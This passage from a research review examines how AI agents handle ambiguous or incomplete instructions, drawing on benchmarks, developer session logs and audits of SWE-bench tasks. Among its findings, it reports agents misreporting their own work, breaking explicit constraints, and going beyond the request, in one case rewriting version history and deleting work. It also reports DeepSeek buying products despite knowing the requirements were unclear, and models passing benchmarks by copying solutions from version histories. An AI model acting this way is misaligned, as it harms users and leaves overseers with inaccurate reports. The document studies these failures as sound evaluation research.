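| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 | 0.391 | 0.214 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi-DR | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 | 0.431 | 0.259 |

Silence was the most common response in every pairing of agent and benchmark except DR Tulu on DeepResearch Bench. Agents asked for clarification even less often when only one kind of detail was missing. When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 asked in 1.7 percent of ResearchQA runs and never asked on the other two benchmarks.

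Average scores fell by between 26 and 65 percent. For the two agents that provide citations, however, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them did not change significantly. The reports met less of the original need but were about as well supported as before, as one would expect from wrong-goal completion.

One query asked about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the researchers removed the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. When queries were missing scope or terminology, a smaller share of the agents' search terms came from the user's query, and usually a larger share came from no visible source, which suggests that the model was filling the gap with what it had learned in training.

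The drop in scores measures the effect of the missing information, which isn't the same as the effect of failing to notice that it was missing. No agent could reliably guess that a question about bleeding was about tonsils. In some Unaware runs, the omission also made no difference. DR Tulu scored 1.0 on a question about an eczema drug both with and without the words "moderate-to-severe", and asking about severity would have wasted the user's time.

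In three of the four conditions, answers lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it stated none. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mostly when it is large, and a large gap is harder to fill correctly, so stating the assumption need not have made the answers worse. In one query, the researchers replaced the name of a fungus with "a fungus". DR Tulu wrote that it would cover two kinds of organism, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25, but its explanation let the reader see what had gone wrong.

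### Acting without a readable task

A vague research question still tells the agent something about the goal. Liu and colleagues went further and replaced the task description with "xxxx", but kept the agent's history, the current scene and the available actions. They used 400 moments from runs in three simulated environments: a household (ALFWorld), a set of science experiments (ScienceWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). Five models each responded to every moment ten times, and the prompt explicitly allowed them to ask a question.

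GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81.3 percent of its responses in the household, 36.7 percent in the science environment and 94.6 percent in the shop. The three Qwen models acted at least 88 percent of the time in each environment. Models were generally more likely to act when the scene made the next step obvious. In the household, for example, the obvious step after carrying an object to a closed cabinet was to open the cabinet. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7 percent of its responses in such cases, compared with 28.9 percent when it still had to choose an object, a destination or a procedure.

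An obvious next step can be a reasonable clue to the goal, since the earlier actions came from runs with a real task. Some actions, such as looking around, are harmless whatever the goal is, but purchases are not. DeepSeek acted 960 times in the shop and acknowledged in 920 of those responses that the requirements were missing or unclear. An automated judge found that all 920 actions depended on the missing details.

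A second experiment used more realistic gaps and let the agents work through whole tasks. Each of the five models attempted 150 episodes per environment under three conditions, for a total of 6,750:

- the full task, with questions allowed
- a corrupted task, with questions allowed
- the same corrupted task, with questions blocked

In the household, "put a kettle in the shelf" might become "kettle shelf". In the science environment, the instruction might say to put an object in "the box" without specifying whether a given result called for the red box or the green one. In the shop, an item might have two conflicting sizes. An agent that asked about a missing requirement received the entire original task, but any other question, such as where an object was, got an empty reply.

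Agents asked no questions in 1,849 (82.2 percent) of the 2,250 episodes with a corrupted task and questions allowed. In many of those episodes, a question would have been unnecessary. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 94.7 percent of household episodes with the full task and 94.0 percent with the corrupted task and no questions, so it evidently had little trouble understanding corrupted tasks such as "kettle shelf".

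The science environment is a better test, because an agent can't work out which box the requester wants by looking at the boxes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 84.0 percent of episodes with the full task, 52.0 percent with the corrupted task when it could ask, and 35.3 percent with the corrupted task when it couldn't. It asked in only about a fifth of the episodes where it could, and each time it asked, it received the original task. In 62 matched episodes, it succeeded with the full task but failed with the corrupted one when it could ask, and in 59 of those failures it hadn't asked anything.

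Liu and colleagues also found that models can ignore a task description that is complete and clear. They trained seven models on recorded runs, then swapped the task at a given moment for one that made the recorded action wrong. The share of responses that repeated the recorded action rose during training in 20 of 21 combinations of model and environment, including from 6 to 55 percent for Ministral-8B in the household environment. The models also paid less attention to the words of the task, as measured by the weights that link one part of a text to another. Lower attention doesn't prove that a model uses the task less, but the repeated actions are hard to explain otherwise. An agent like this could complete the wrong task without considering the ambiguity, because it can choose its next action from the scene alone.

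### Recognizing ambiguity when asked

If models can identify an ambiguous instruction when asked about it directly, they are less likely to have missed the ambiguity when they don't mention it during a task. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. In one test the models answered the questions, and in another they judged whether each question was ambiguous.

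Nine of the ten models identified 55 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions. When they simply had to answer, each of the ten asked for clarification on fewer than 5 percent of those questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models can detect ambiguity but don't show it in their answers.

The results for clear questions weaken that conclusion. GPT-4o recognized 80.3 percent of the ambiguous questions, but it also called most of the clear ones ambiguous, getting only 38.1 percent of them right. Those two figures average 59.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The ten models' averages range from about 51 to 62 percent. Many of the models seem to have answered "ambiguous" rather freely once someone raised the possibility, without reliably identifying the questions that needed clarification.

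Giving the models relevant passages from Wikipedia made them even less likely to ask. Su and Cardie think the passages acted as a sign that the question had an answer. Agents could be especially prone to this because they collect documents and search results throughout a run.

Other researchers have used linear probes to look for signs of ambiguity inside models. These probes are simple classifiers trained to predict something, such as whether a question is ambiguous, from a model's internal activity. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a small number of neurons were enough to detect ambiguous questions, even in a test where the models always answered directly, so the information was present even when the answers didn't show it.

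Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *FinInteract*, found something similar with questions about company accounts. A question about Meta's operating income for 2023, for example, could refer to the whole company ($46.75 billion) or to its Family of Apps segment ($62.87 billion). In two open models, a probe identified with 80 percent accuracy whether a question was unclear about the part of the company or about the definition of the figure, compared with 60 percent for always guessing the more common type. The researchers caution that a probe shows only that information is available, not that the model uses it. A probe might also pick up on wording instead of ambiguity.

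### Failing to notice or failing to act

DeepSeek's purchases are the clearest evidence that an agent can notice a gap in its instructions and fail to act on it. The model wrote that it didn't know the requirements, but it bought the product anyway, even though it had permission to ask. However, "xxxx" is an unusually obvious gap, so the purchases are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a request like "could we paginate?", which reads like a complete instruction.

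When a gap is less obvious, it is more plausible that the agent failed to notice it. Wang and colleagues asked five people to read the relevant passage and record the correct answer to the financial questions. The annotators reported noticing a second defensible answer less than 8 percent of the time. People also let ambiguity pass in conversation. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) finds that when references were unclear in a collaborative task, people usually assumed a meaning and continued, while language models sometimes asked for clarification.

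In Zhao and colleagues' study of duplicate records, the newest models stopped once they found concrete evidence of a second reading. This also suggests that the obstacle is noticing the second reading, at least for these models in this kind of task.

Sometimes the agent notices a problem too late. *AgentAbstain* describes agents that are told to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. They cancel first, then discover that there is no suitable seat, and only then tell the user. A transcript like this contains a clear acknowledgment of the problem, but it comes after the original booking is lost.

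The harness also affects how often a model asks for clarification. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for managing computer systems, found that the same model asked about three times as often in the Codex harness as in another harness, OpenCode. The study conjectures that this is because Codex makes asking the user an explicit option. If so, the model sometimes stayed silent in OpenCode because it had no obvious way to raise a gap it could recognize. The study also found that agents tended to guess or defer when the intent was extremely vague, perhaps because they couldn't identify a particular detail to ask about.

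An agent may ask a question without understanding the ambiguity. When Wang and colleagues let models put yes-or-no questions to a simulated user, GPT-5 asked in 98.8 percent of cases, but its final answers matched the intended reading only 20.2 percent of the time. GPT-4o asked in 99.4 percent of cases and matched it 4.6 percent of the time. When the researchers supplied the missing information, both models matched it more than 93 percent of the time. The models' questions usually touched on the right kind of ambiguity, but only about one first question in twenty focused on it. Since every question in the benchmark was ambiguous, the high rates of asking don't show whether the models could tell when a question was needed.

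So the evidence suggests that agents fail to act when the gap is blatant, but it doesn't establish a single cause of failures on ordinary ambiguous requests. A more direct test would pause an agent just before it commits to a reading and copy the run several times. Some copies would continue as normal, while in others the agent would first answer whether the instruction had another plausible meaning. The test would also need to include clear instructions, because the question itself could prompt an agent to find ambiguity where there was none.

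## How often agents misread the task

The largest count of misread requests comes from Tang and colleagues' study of developers' sessions, which includes the pagination case. They searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118 such episodes, and in 26.95 percent of them the agent had misread what the developer wanted.

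This is a share of complaints, not of requests. It comes to about 4,340 episodes. Even if each happened in a different session, only 21 percent of sessions would contain one.

### From chat logs to episodes

Most of the sessions (14,789) are chat histories that developers exported with a tool called SpecStory and published on GitHub. They date from September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 come from SWE-chat, a collection of command-line sessions that developers agreed to make public between January and April 2026. About 60 percent of all the sessions took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line.

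GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may only make sense next to an instruction in the third. It described each breakdown, with supporting quotations. This produced 29,896 records, almost half of which the same model rejected in a second pass. In over a third of the rejected records, GPT-5.4 had reported that the agent hadn't done something, when the log might just not have shown it. In another fifth, it had reported that the agent misjudged the developer's intention, although the developer had never objected.

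Two experts checked 200 of the remaining records and judged 93 percent of them genuine. Annotators also compared 30 full sessions with their records and rated coverage at 1.77 out of 2, so the method seems to find most objections developers put in writing.

The total still depends on what counts as an objection. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of SWE-chat in which users pushed back in 41 percent of turns. Using their own method, they found only 0.051 episodes per developer message on the command line. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one episode can span several messages, but the large gap suggests that Tang and colleagues used a much stricter standard.

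### Misread intent and other failures

GPT-5.4 then labeled each episode with one or more kinds of failure, so the percentages in the table add up to more than 100.

| What the agent did | All episodes (%) | Editor (%) | Command line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33 | 32.26 | 49.49 |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95 | 28.39 | 24.31 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58 | 20.36 | 26.66 |
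| Wrote faulty code | 17.82 | 22.89 | 8.49 |
| Misjudged the project or software | 11.56 | 12.78 | 9.30 |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20 | 11.50 | 7.80 |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.87 | 2.09 | 4.32 |

Some of these categories overlap. In 39.29 percent of the episodes where the agent went beyond the request, it also misread the developer's intent.

GPT-5.4 attributed 44.10 percent of the misread-intent episodes to an underspecified instruction. That is about 1,900 episodes, or 12 percent of the total. But labels for causes are less reliable than labels for kinds of failure. On a sample of 100 episodes, GPT-5.4 matched the researchers' agreed label for the kind of failure 84 percent of the time, but their label for the cause only 72 percent of the time. The two researchers had agreed on the cause in only 65 percent of cases before discussing the sample.

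The definitions may be partly responsible. The codebook describes misread intent as a case where the request left room for interpretation and the agent chose the wrong interpretation. It describes the underspecified-instruction cause in almost the same words. Taken literally, nearly every misread-intent episode should have that cause, but GPT-5.4 assigned it to 44.10 percent of them. It may have reserved the label for larger gaps, and it could also mark the cause as undetermined, which it did for 26.85 percent of all episodes. The 44.10 percent is therefore a rough estimate of how often the wording was the main problem, and the other requests weren't necessarily clear.

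### Cost and correction

In 90.50 percent of all episodes, the agent wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust without damaging the software or other systems. Another 8.44 percent involved damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent rewriting a project's version history and deleting work the developer hadn't saved to it. These figures cover every kind of failure in the table, and the breakdown for misreadings alone could be different.

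Wasted effort and reversible damage are hard to tell apart. GPT-5.4 matched the researchers' severity labels only 64 percent of the time. It classed the pagination case as wasted effort, although the agent had built the wrong design. It classed the case where an agent put a slide into the wrong format as reversible damage. When the researchers reran the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, the two models often disagreed about which of these two labels applied. Both put hard-to-reverse damage below 2 percent.

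The logs show a resolution in only 9.33 percent of episodes. Among those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pointed it out in 91.49 percent, the developer took over in 5.52 percent, and the agent corrected itself without being told in 2.99 percent. Many of the remaining episodes may also have been resolved, since developers are more likely to report a problem than to confirm that it's gone.

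The method also makes self-correction look rarer than it is. It counts episodes in which a developer objected, so it usually misses cases where an agent notices its own misreading and fixes it before anyone complains. The figures show that developers did most of the correcting once they had complained, but don't measure how often agents catch their own mistakes.

### Editors, command lines and the trend over time

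Developers objected more often in editors (0.132 episodes per message) than on the command line (0.051). Given the shares in the table, that is roughly one visible misreading for every 27 messages in an editor and one for every 80 on the command line. Command-line users tend to assign more work per message, so the difference per unit of work is probably smaller. GPT-5.4 also attributed a larger share of episodes to underspecified instructions in editors (17.65 percent) than on the command line (11.15 percent).

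When agents caused damage, it reached outside systems, such as a live website, in 7.82 percent of command-line cases, compared with 1.60 percent of editor cases. The command-line users had different agents and tasks, so the interface may not be the reason. However, the main differences between the two groups persisted when Tang and colleagues looked only at the SpecStory sessions.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell by about 0.008 a month. Agents may have improved, but command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message, also became more common.

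Misread intent's share of all episodes fell over the period, but it rose slightly within both editor sessions and command-line sessions, though neither rise was statistically significant. The overall drop therefore seems to come from the same shift in the mix of sessions, and there is no sign that agents improved faster at reading intent than at everything else. Faulty code did become a smaller share of the complaints in both groups. Broken constraints became a larger share, which Tang and colleagues think may be because training rewards working code more readily than keeping to what the developer asked.

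### Misreadings that draw no complaint

A developer who gets the wrong design may rewrite it by hand, throw it away, or accept it without realizing there was another option. Tang and colleagues deliberately left these cases out of the count because a chat log can't show them.

Leaving out failures that developers didn't object to affects the 26.95 percent share for misreadings as well as the total. Suppose developers object to only half of all misreadings (an invented figure) but to all other failures, and that the categories don't overlap. Then the 27 misreadings in every 100 visible episodes represent 54 real ones, and the true share is 54 out of 127, or 43 percent. The researchers expect developers to complain more reliably about broken constraints and overreach than about small bugs, which they can fix themselves, but nobody knows how reliably developers complain about misreadings.

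Users sometimes change their minds in ways that look like corrections, which inflates the count of misreadings. The people in the study chose to publish their logs, so they are probably more enthusiastic early users than the average developer, and their projects are mostly public.

### Shares from other settings

*ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of phone agents, has a much higher figure. For the benchmark, the researchers interviewed 28 people in China aged 59 to 84 about what they would like an agent to do on their phones, and collected 249 instructions. Many describe a problem instead of an action, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." An agent called AutoGLM attempted 130 of the tasks on live apps and failed 63. The researchers put 36 of those failures (57.1 percent) in a category called "Intent/Capability Boundary".

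Some of the 36 runs are misreadings, such as the one in which the agent treated the complaint about the sound as a question to answer. The category also includes runs in which the agent kept looking for a function that the app didn't have or that the agent wasn't allowed to use. An agent can understand a request and still fail in that way, so 57.1 percent is an upper limit on the share of misreadings.

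Zhan and colleagues also rewrote 100 of the instructions as short, direct commands with the same goal. AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61, and those of a second model, Qwen3-VL-Flash, from 23 to 46. AutoGLM improved by about as much on the 18 instructions that the researchers had already classed as clear (from 5 to 9 successes, a gain of 22 percentage points) as on the other 82 (from 32 to 52, a gain of 24 points). The clear group is small, but the result suggests that direct commands were easier for the agent to carry out even when the original wording was clear, so unclear wording may not explain all the extra failures.

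An older figure comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed 1,642 runs by seven multi-agent systems, most of them using models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. Its taxonomy, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure, including failing to follow the requirements of the task, which had a prevalence of 11.8 percent. This kind of failure is closer to breaking an explicit constraint than to misreading a vague request. A model did most of the labeling, and it agreed with human experts fairly well (kappa = 0.77).

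Averaging 26.95, 57.1 and 11.8 percent would be a mistake, because they are shares of different things. The first is a share of complaints, the second is a share of one agent's failures, and the third comes from a set of runs that includes successes. AutoGLM's 36 failures are 27.7 percent of all the tasks it attempted on live apps. That is close to the figure for coding sessions, but the coding figure is a share of complaints, not of attempted tasks.

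A category's share of failures can also rise when an agent gets better. Twenty-one of AutoGLM's failures were problems with planning or keeping track of progress. If its developers fixed all of those and nothing else, the intent category would make up 36 of the remaining 42 failures, or 86 percent, even though the number of misreadings hadn't changed.

Studies also sort failures into different categories. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a taxonomy for agents that work for different people and maps its categories to those of MAST, an earlier taxonomy. The paper calls the mapping approximate. Its "scope distortion" category is closest to MAST's category for disobeying the task specification, but some of the new categories have no equivalent in MAST.

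Even people using the same categories can reasonably classify the same run differently. *JarvisGUI* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, gives the example of an agent that moves to the second device before a file has finished uploading. The agent may have forgotten where the file was going, clicked the wrong button, or misread the progress message. The researchers considered assigning causes subjective and unreliable, so they described what agents did instead. In *MAESTRO* (2026), models used as judges also sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong, even though they received the same answers and the same definitions of failure.

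### Who decides which reading was right

All of these counts depend on someone knowing the intended goal. The counts from coding sessions rely on the developer objecting. In *ElderBench*, researchers judged what the older adults had meant. In many coding benchmarks, the intended goal is whatever the automated tests accept, and the tests can be wrong.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test for coding models, has 500 problems taken from real software projects. The model sees a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, and has to pass all the tests without seeing them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems,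 or about 82.

One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description. A model that solves the problem but calls its function something else will fail. The audit classed 35.5 percent of the problems as too narrow in this way.

In another problem, the original developers fixed three bugs at once. The description covered only one of them but the tests checked all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed the tests. Another 18.8 percent of the audited problems had tests that required something the description left out.

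These failures are not misreadings, because the models did the task they were given. Nothing in the descriptions indicates the name get_annotation or the two extra bugs.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then found similar problems there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. A review by agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent), while software engineers counted 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit, which estimated that 15 to 24 percent of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguous descriptions and overly narrow tests.

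The reviewers had to separate truly underspecified tasks from those with ambiguity that a good programmer could resolve by reading the nearby code. An agent makes a mistake when it ignores a convention it could have looked up, but not when it fails to guess an arbitrary name. The distinction isn't always obvious, and the engineers and the agents chose overlapping categories in only 74 percent of the cases the agents flagged.

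Flawed tests can also hide misreadings. The engineers judged that 9.4 percent of all tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. Such tests might also accept a fix for the wrong problem. Models can also pass without working out what the requester wanted. On a SWE-bench Verified problem whose tests require the setting edit_only, GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that the setting had appeared in a later version. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

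Benchmark failures can overstate or understate how often agents misread a task. Overstatement is the greater risk with strong models, because broken tasks make up a growing share of the ones they fail. The highest pass rate that OpenAI cites for SWE-Bench Pro is 80.3 percent, which leaves about 144 failed tasks. OpenAI's agents found 200 broken tasks, roughly 30 of which had tests that were too lenient. The other 170 or so could cause a correct solution to fail, so in principle they could account for every remaining failure. They probably don't, since models do pass some broken tasks, but anyone who sorts a leading model's failures by cause should first check whether the tasks are broken.

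Careful task construction reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Chen and colleagues verified the acceptable outcomes for each of their shopping, video and map tasks, including reasonable alternatives. Two independent reviewers then examined a sample of 40 tasks and both accepted 90 percent, leaving four that at least one reviewer didn't accept.

A better way to count misreadings would be to give several people exactly what the agent had and have them list every reading they consider reasonable before they see what the agent did. OpenAI's engineers judged the tasks with the tests and the reference solution in front of them, which can make one reading look more obvious than it was. A researcher could then say that an agent misread the request if nobody had listed its reading. If the reading was on the list but the requester wanted a different one, as with infinite scroll, the agent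 made a reasonable guess but completed the wrong task, which it could have avoided by asking. The model that failed for not naming its function get_annotation would not count as having misread anything.

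## How rarely agents ask, and why

In everyday coding sessions, agents seldom ask users to clarify a request. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns. A turn runs from a user's message to the end of the agent's response. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back against its work in 45.7 percent.

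Tang and colleagues took some of their sessions from the same collection, which has since grown. The September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions by 589 users in more than 700 public software projects. The rates above cover only Claude Code, which accounts for about 69 percent of the sessions. The users are early adopters who installed a tool that publishes their logs, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project. If a developer threw away everything the agent did, the log never reached the collection, so some of the worst failures are probably missing.

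The pushback includes corrections, refusals and reports of broken code, and most of it doesn't concern misread requests. A user who writes "actually, let's do X instead" counts as correcting the agent even if the user has changed their mind. A small language model labeled the prompts, and its labels matched the researchers' on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases.

A clarifying question wouldn't have prevented every interruption. In one session, a developer asked the agent to update a README file (a project's introductory notes). The request was clear, but the agent began running installation commands. The developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

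Agents asked questions in 3 percent of turns, but most turns don't call for one. The median turn lasts about 20 seconds, and many prompts are requests to explain code or save a change to the project's history. Agents asked more often when the user wanted code written or restructured (6.8 percent of turns) than when the user wanted an explanation or a test (2.7 percent).

In Tang and colleagues' command-line sessions, developers complained of a misreading about once in every 80 messages. An agent that asked one extra question before each of those misreadings would raise its rate of asking by only about 1.25 percentage points. It would need to ask more often than that, because many misreadings draw no complaint. But the overall rate is a poor measure of whether an agent asks enough, since it could ask in 3 percent of turns and still ask in the wrong ones.

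### Anthropic's figures for the same agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, the opposite of the pattern in SWE-chat. The comparison covers 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software company, says in a blog post about the study that on the most complex goals, the agent asked in 16.4 percent of turns and users interrupted in 7.1 percent.

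The two studies probably count different things. SWE-chat's example of a clarification stop is a call to AskUserQuestion, a tool that lets the agent ask a question with a set of options. The collection contains 8,601 of these calls, or 3.8 per 100 prompts. That is close to the reported rate, so Baumann and colleagues may have counted only these calls and left out questions the agent wrote at the end of an ordinary reply.

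Anthropic used its model Claude to identify why the agent had stopped. The agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21 percent, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 percent, to ask for credentials or access in 12 percent, and to ask for approval in 11 percent. Asking for a password can't settle what the user meant, but some of the choices between approaches probably could, such as one between page numbers and infinite scroll.

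Users also interrupt for different reasons. They stepped in to supply missing context or corrections in 32 percent of interruptions, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17 percent. Experienced users interrupted in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users, who were more likely to approve each action in advance. Comparing questions with interruptions therefore shows who stops the work more often, but not whether the agent asks when it should. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

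### How often people ask

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared conversations between people and chatbots with conversations in which a person played the assistant. They report that chatbots sought clarification in 2 percent of their turns, a third as often as the people using them, who did so in 6 percent.

The people who played the assistant asked for clarification as rarely as the chatbots did, in only 2 percent of their turns. But chatbot users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their turns, compared with 3 percent for users of the human assistants. The tasks differed between the datasets, which may explain part of the gap.

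Another possible reason is that the human assistants asked more follow-up questions, which ask for more detail without suggesting that anything was unclear. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the chatbots, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The researchers who labeled the test conversations often disagreed at first about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. The assistants may therefore have differed in how much they found out, despite the matching rates of 2 percent.

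The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for the human assistants. A long answer can cover several readings of a request at once, but an agent that has to send one email or change one booking can't do that.

### Long tasks with details removed

Logs rarely show what would have happened if the agent had asked. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by deleting information from tasks that agents could otherwise do and giving the agents a simulated user to consult. The tasks come from the benchmarks TheAgentCompany (office work at a simulated software firm), SWE-Bench Pro (bug fixes) and MCP-Atlas (tasks that require several software tools).

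A language model first split each instruction into pieces of information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. It gave each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, one for how badly the task would suffer without it (criticality) and one for how easily an agent could guess it (guessability). The researchers then used these scores to choose which pieces to remove:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

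A vital piece that an agent could partly guess has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, while one it couldn't guess at all has a priority of 1.

The researchers deleted one or two pieces of each instruction and ran agents on the shortened version several times to see whether the loss mattered. They called a gap outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded but the end states varied, and benign if every run reached the same successful end state. Of the 285 shortened tasks in the final set, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

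Agents could use a tool to ask the simulated user questions. The user, another language model, answered questions about the deleted pieces and told the agent to use its judgment on everything else. The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked a question, and how many percentage points its success rate rose when the user was available. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

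| Model | MCP-Atlas: asked (%) | Gain | TheAgentCompany: asked (%) | Gain | SWE-Bench Pro: asked (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +32.0 | 87 | +6.5 | 81 | +22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | +31.0 | 48 | +7.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | +32.0 | 79 | +5.9 | 11 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | +26.0 | 18 | +4.8 | 12 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | +21.0 | 32 | +4.2 | 0 | −1.0 |

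On MCP-Atlas, the models succeeded on 87 to 100 percent of the complete tasks and 39 to 47 percent of the shortened ones. With access to the user, they succeeded on 65 to 78 percent of the shortened tasks. Asking recovered much of the loss but not all, even though the user knew exactly what was missing. Only GPT-5.2 on SWE-Bench Pro recovered fully, succeeding on 91 percent of the shortened tasks compared with 88 percent of the complete ones.

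Most of the models asked in more than half of their MCP-Atlas runs, which doesn't fit a simple claim that agents rarely ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79 percent of runs on office tasks and 11 percent on bug fixes, so a rate measured on one kind of work is a poor guide to the rate on another. An agent fixing a bug has a whole code repository to search before it needs to ask anyone. Searching may have helped here, since Sonnet had the highest success rate on the shortened bug fixes without any help (79 percent).

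The test also leaves out the gaps that agents are least likely to notice. If a deletion turned "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" into "Find me all users", the agents would do the shorter task correctly and fail the original. Pu and colleagues discarded such cases because the result was a valid new task. That makes sense for a study of agents that get stuck, but returning every user is a clear example of wrong-goal completion. AM-Bench kept such gaps, and the agents it tested rarely asked about them.

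All 285 tasks have information deleted outright. In a side test, Pu and colleagues instead replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file". They found that agents often made confident but wrong assumptions in these cases, whereas a deletion could make the gap easier to notice. This fits the pattern for missing and ambiguous goals in AM-Bench.

### Shortened bug reports

To find out whether agents can tell when to ask a question, researchers also have to test them on complete instructions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. They posted the study in February 2025 and later revised it, and the newest models they tested are Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder.

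GPT-4o wrote a short version of each report that kept the technical terms but dropped much of the detail, especially code samples and error messages. Each agent received either the short or the full version, along with one of three prompts that differed in how strongly they encouraged questions. The neutral prompt said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check that it had everything it needed, and the strong one said that questions were critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked questions about each version.

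| Model | Neutral: short / full (%) | Moderate: short / full (%) | Strong: short / full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

A model that recognizes missing information should have a large gap between the two numbers in each pair. With strong encouragement to ask, Claude Sonnet 4's gap was 79 percentage points and Llama's was one. Llama almost always asked, so it would score very well on a test made up only of incomplete reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, and DeepSeek-V2 asked less when the prompt encouraged asking more strongly.

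Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions asked in the first three turns, which could penalize a model that looks through the code before asking, as the Claude Sonnet models tended to do. The short bug reports are also vaguer than most real ones, since people who write incomplete reports still tend to paste in an error message or a few lines of code.

In a separate experiment, the prompt required every model to ask questions of a simulated user, who had the full report and knew which files needed changing. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with full reports, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59 percent and Llama 54 percent. Every model did significantly better than with the short report alone but significantly worse than with the full one.

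Qwen 3 Coder asked an average of 6.02 questions per task when it had to, more than any other model. It was evidently able to ask, so something else must explain why it didn't in the first experiment.

### Too many questions and the wrong ones

GPT-5.2 has the opposite problem to Qwen's. It asked in 97 percent of its MCP-Atlas runs in the LHAW test, although 20 percent of those tasks had benign gaps. Even if the 3 percent of runs without a question all involved benign gaps, the model still asked in 85 percent of the benign runs.

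Pu and colleagues used a language model to check every run that contained questions for faults. It flagged unnecessary questions in 38 percent of GPT-5.2's runs, compared with 8 to 22 percent for the other models. It flagged asking too little in 31 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's runs, 27 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's and 25 percent for each of the two Claude models, so the difference between the Gemini and Claude families is small. These figures leave out runs in which the agent asked nothing, where asking too little would be most obvious.

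The most common fault was in how agents worded their questions. The judge criticized question quality in 97 percent of GPT-5.2's runs and 45 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's, mainly because the agents packed several questions into one. Users who get three questions at once may answer only the first. The judge also thought GPT-5.2 had misinterpreted the reply in 30 percent of its runs.

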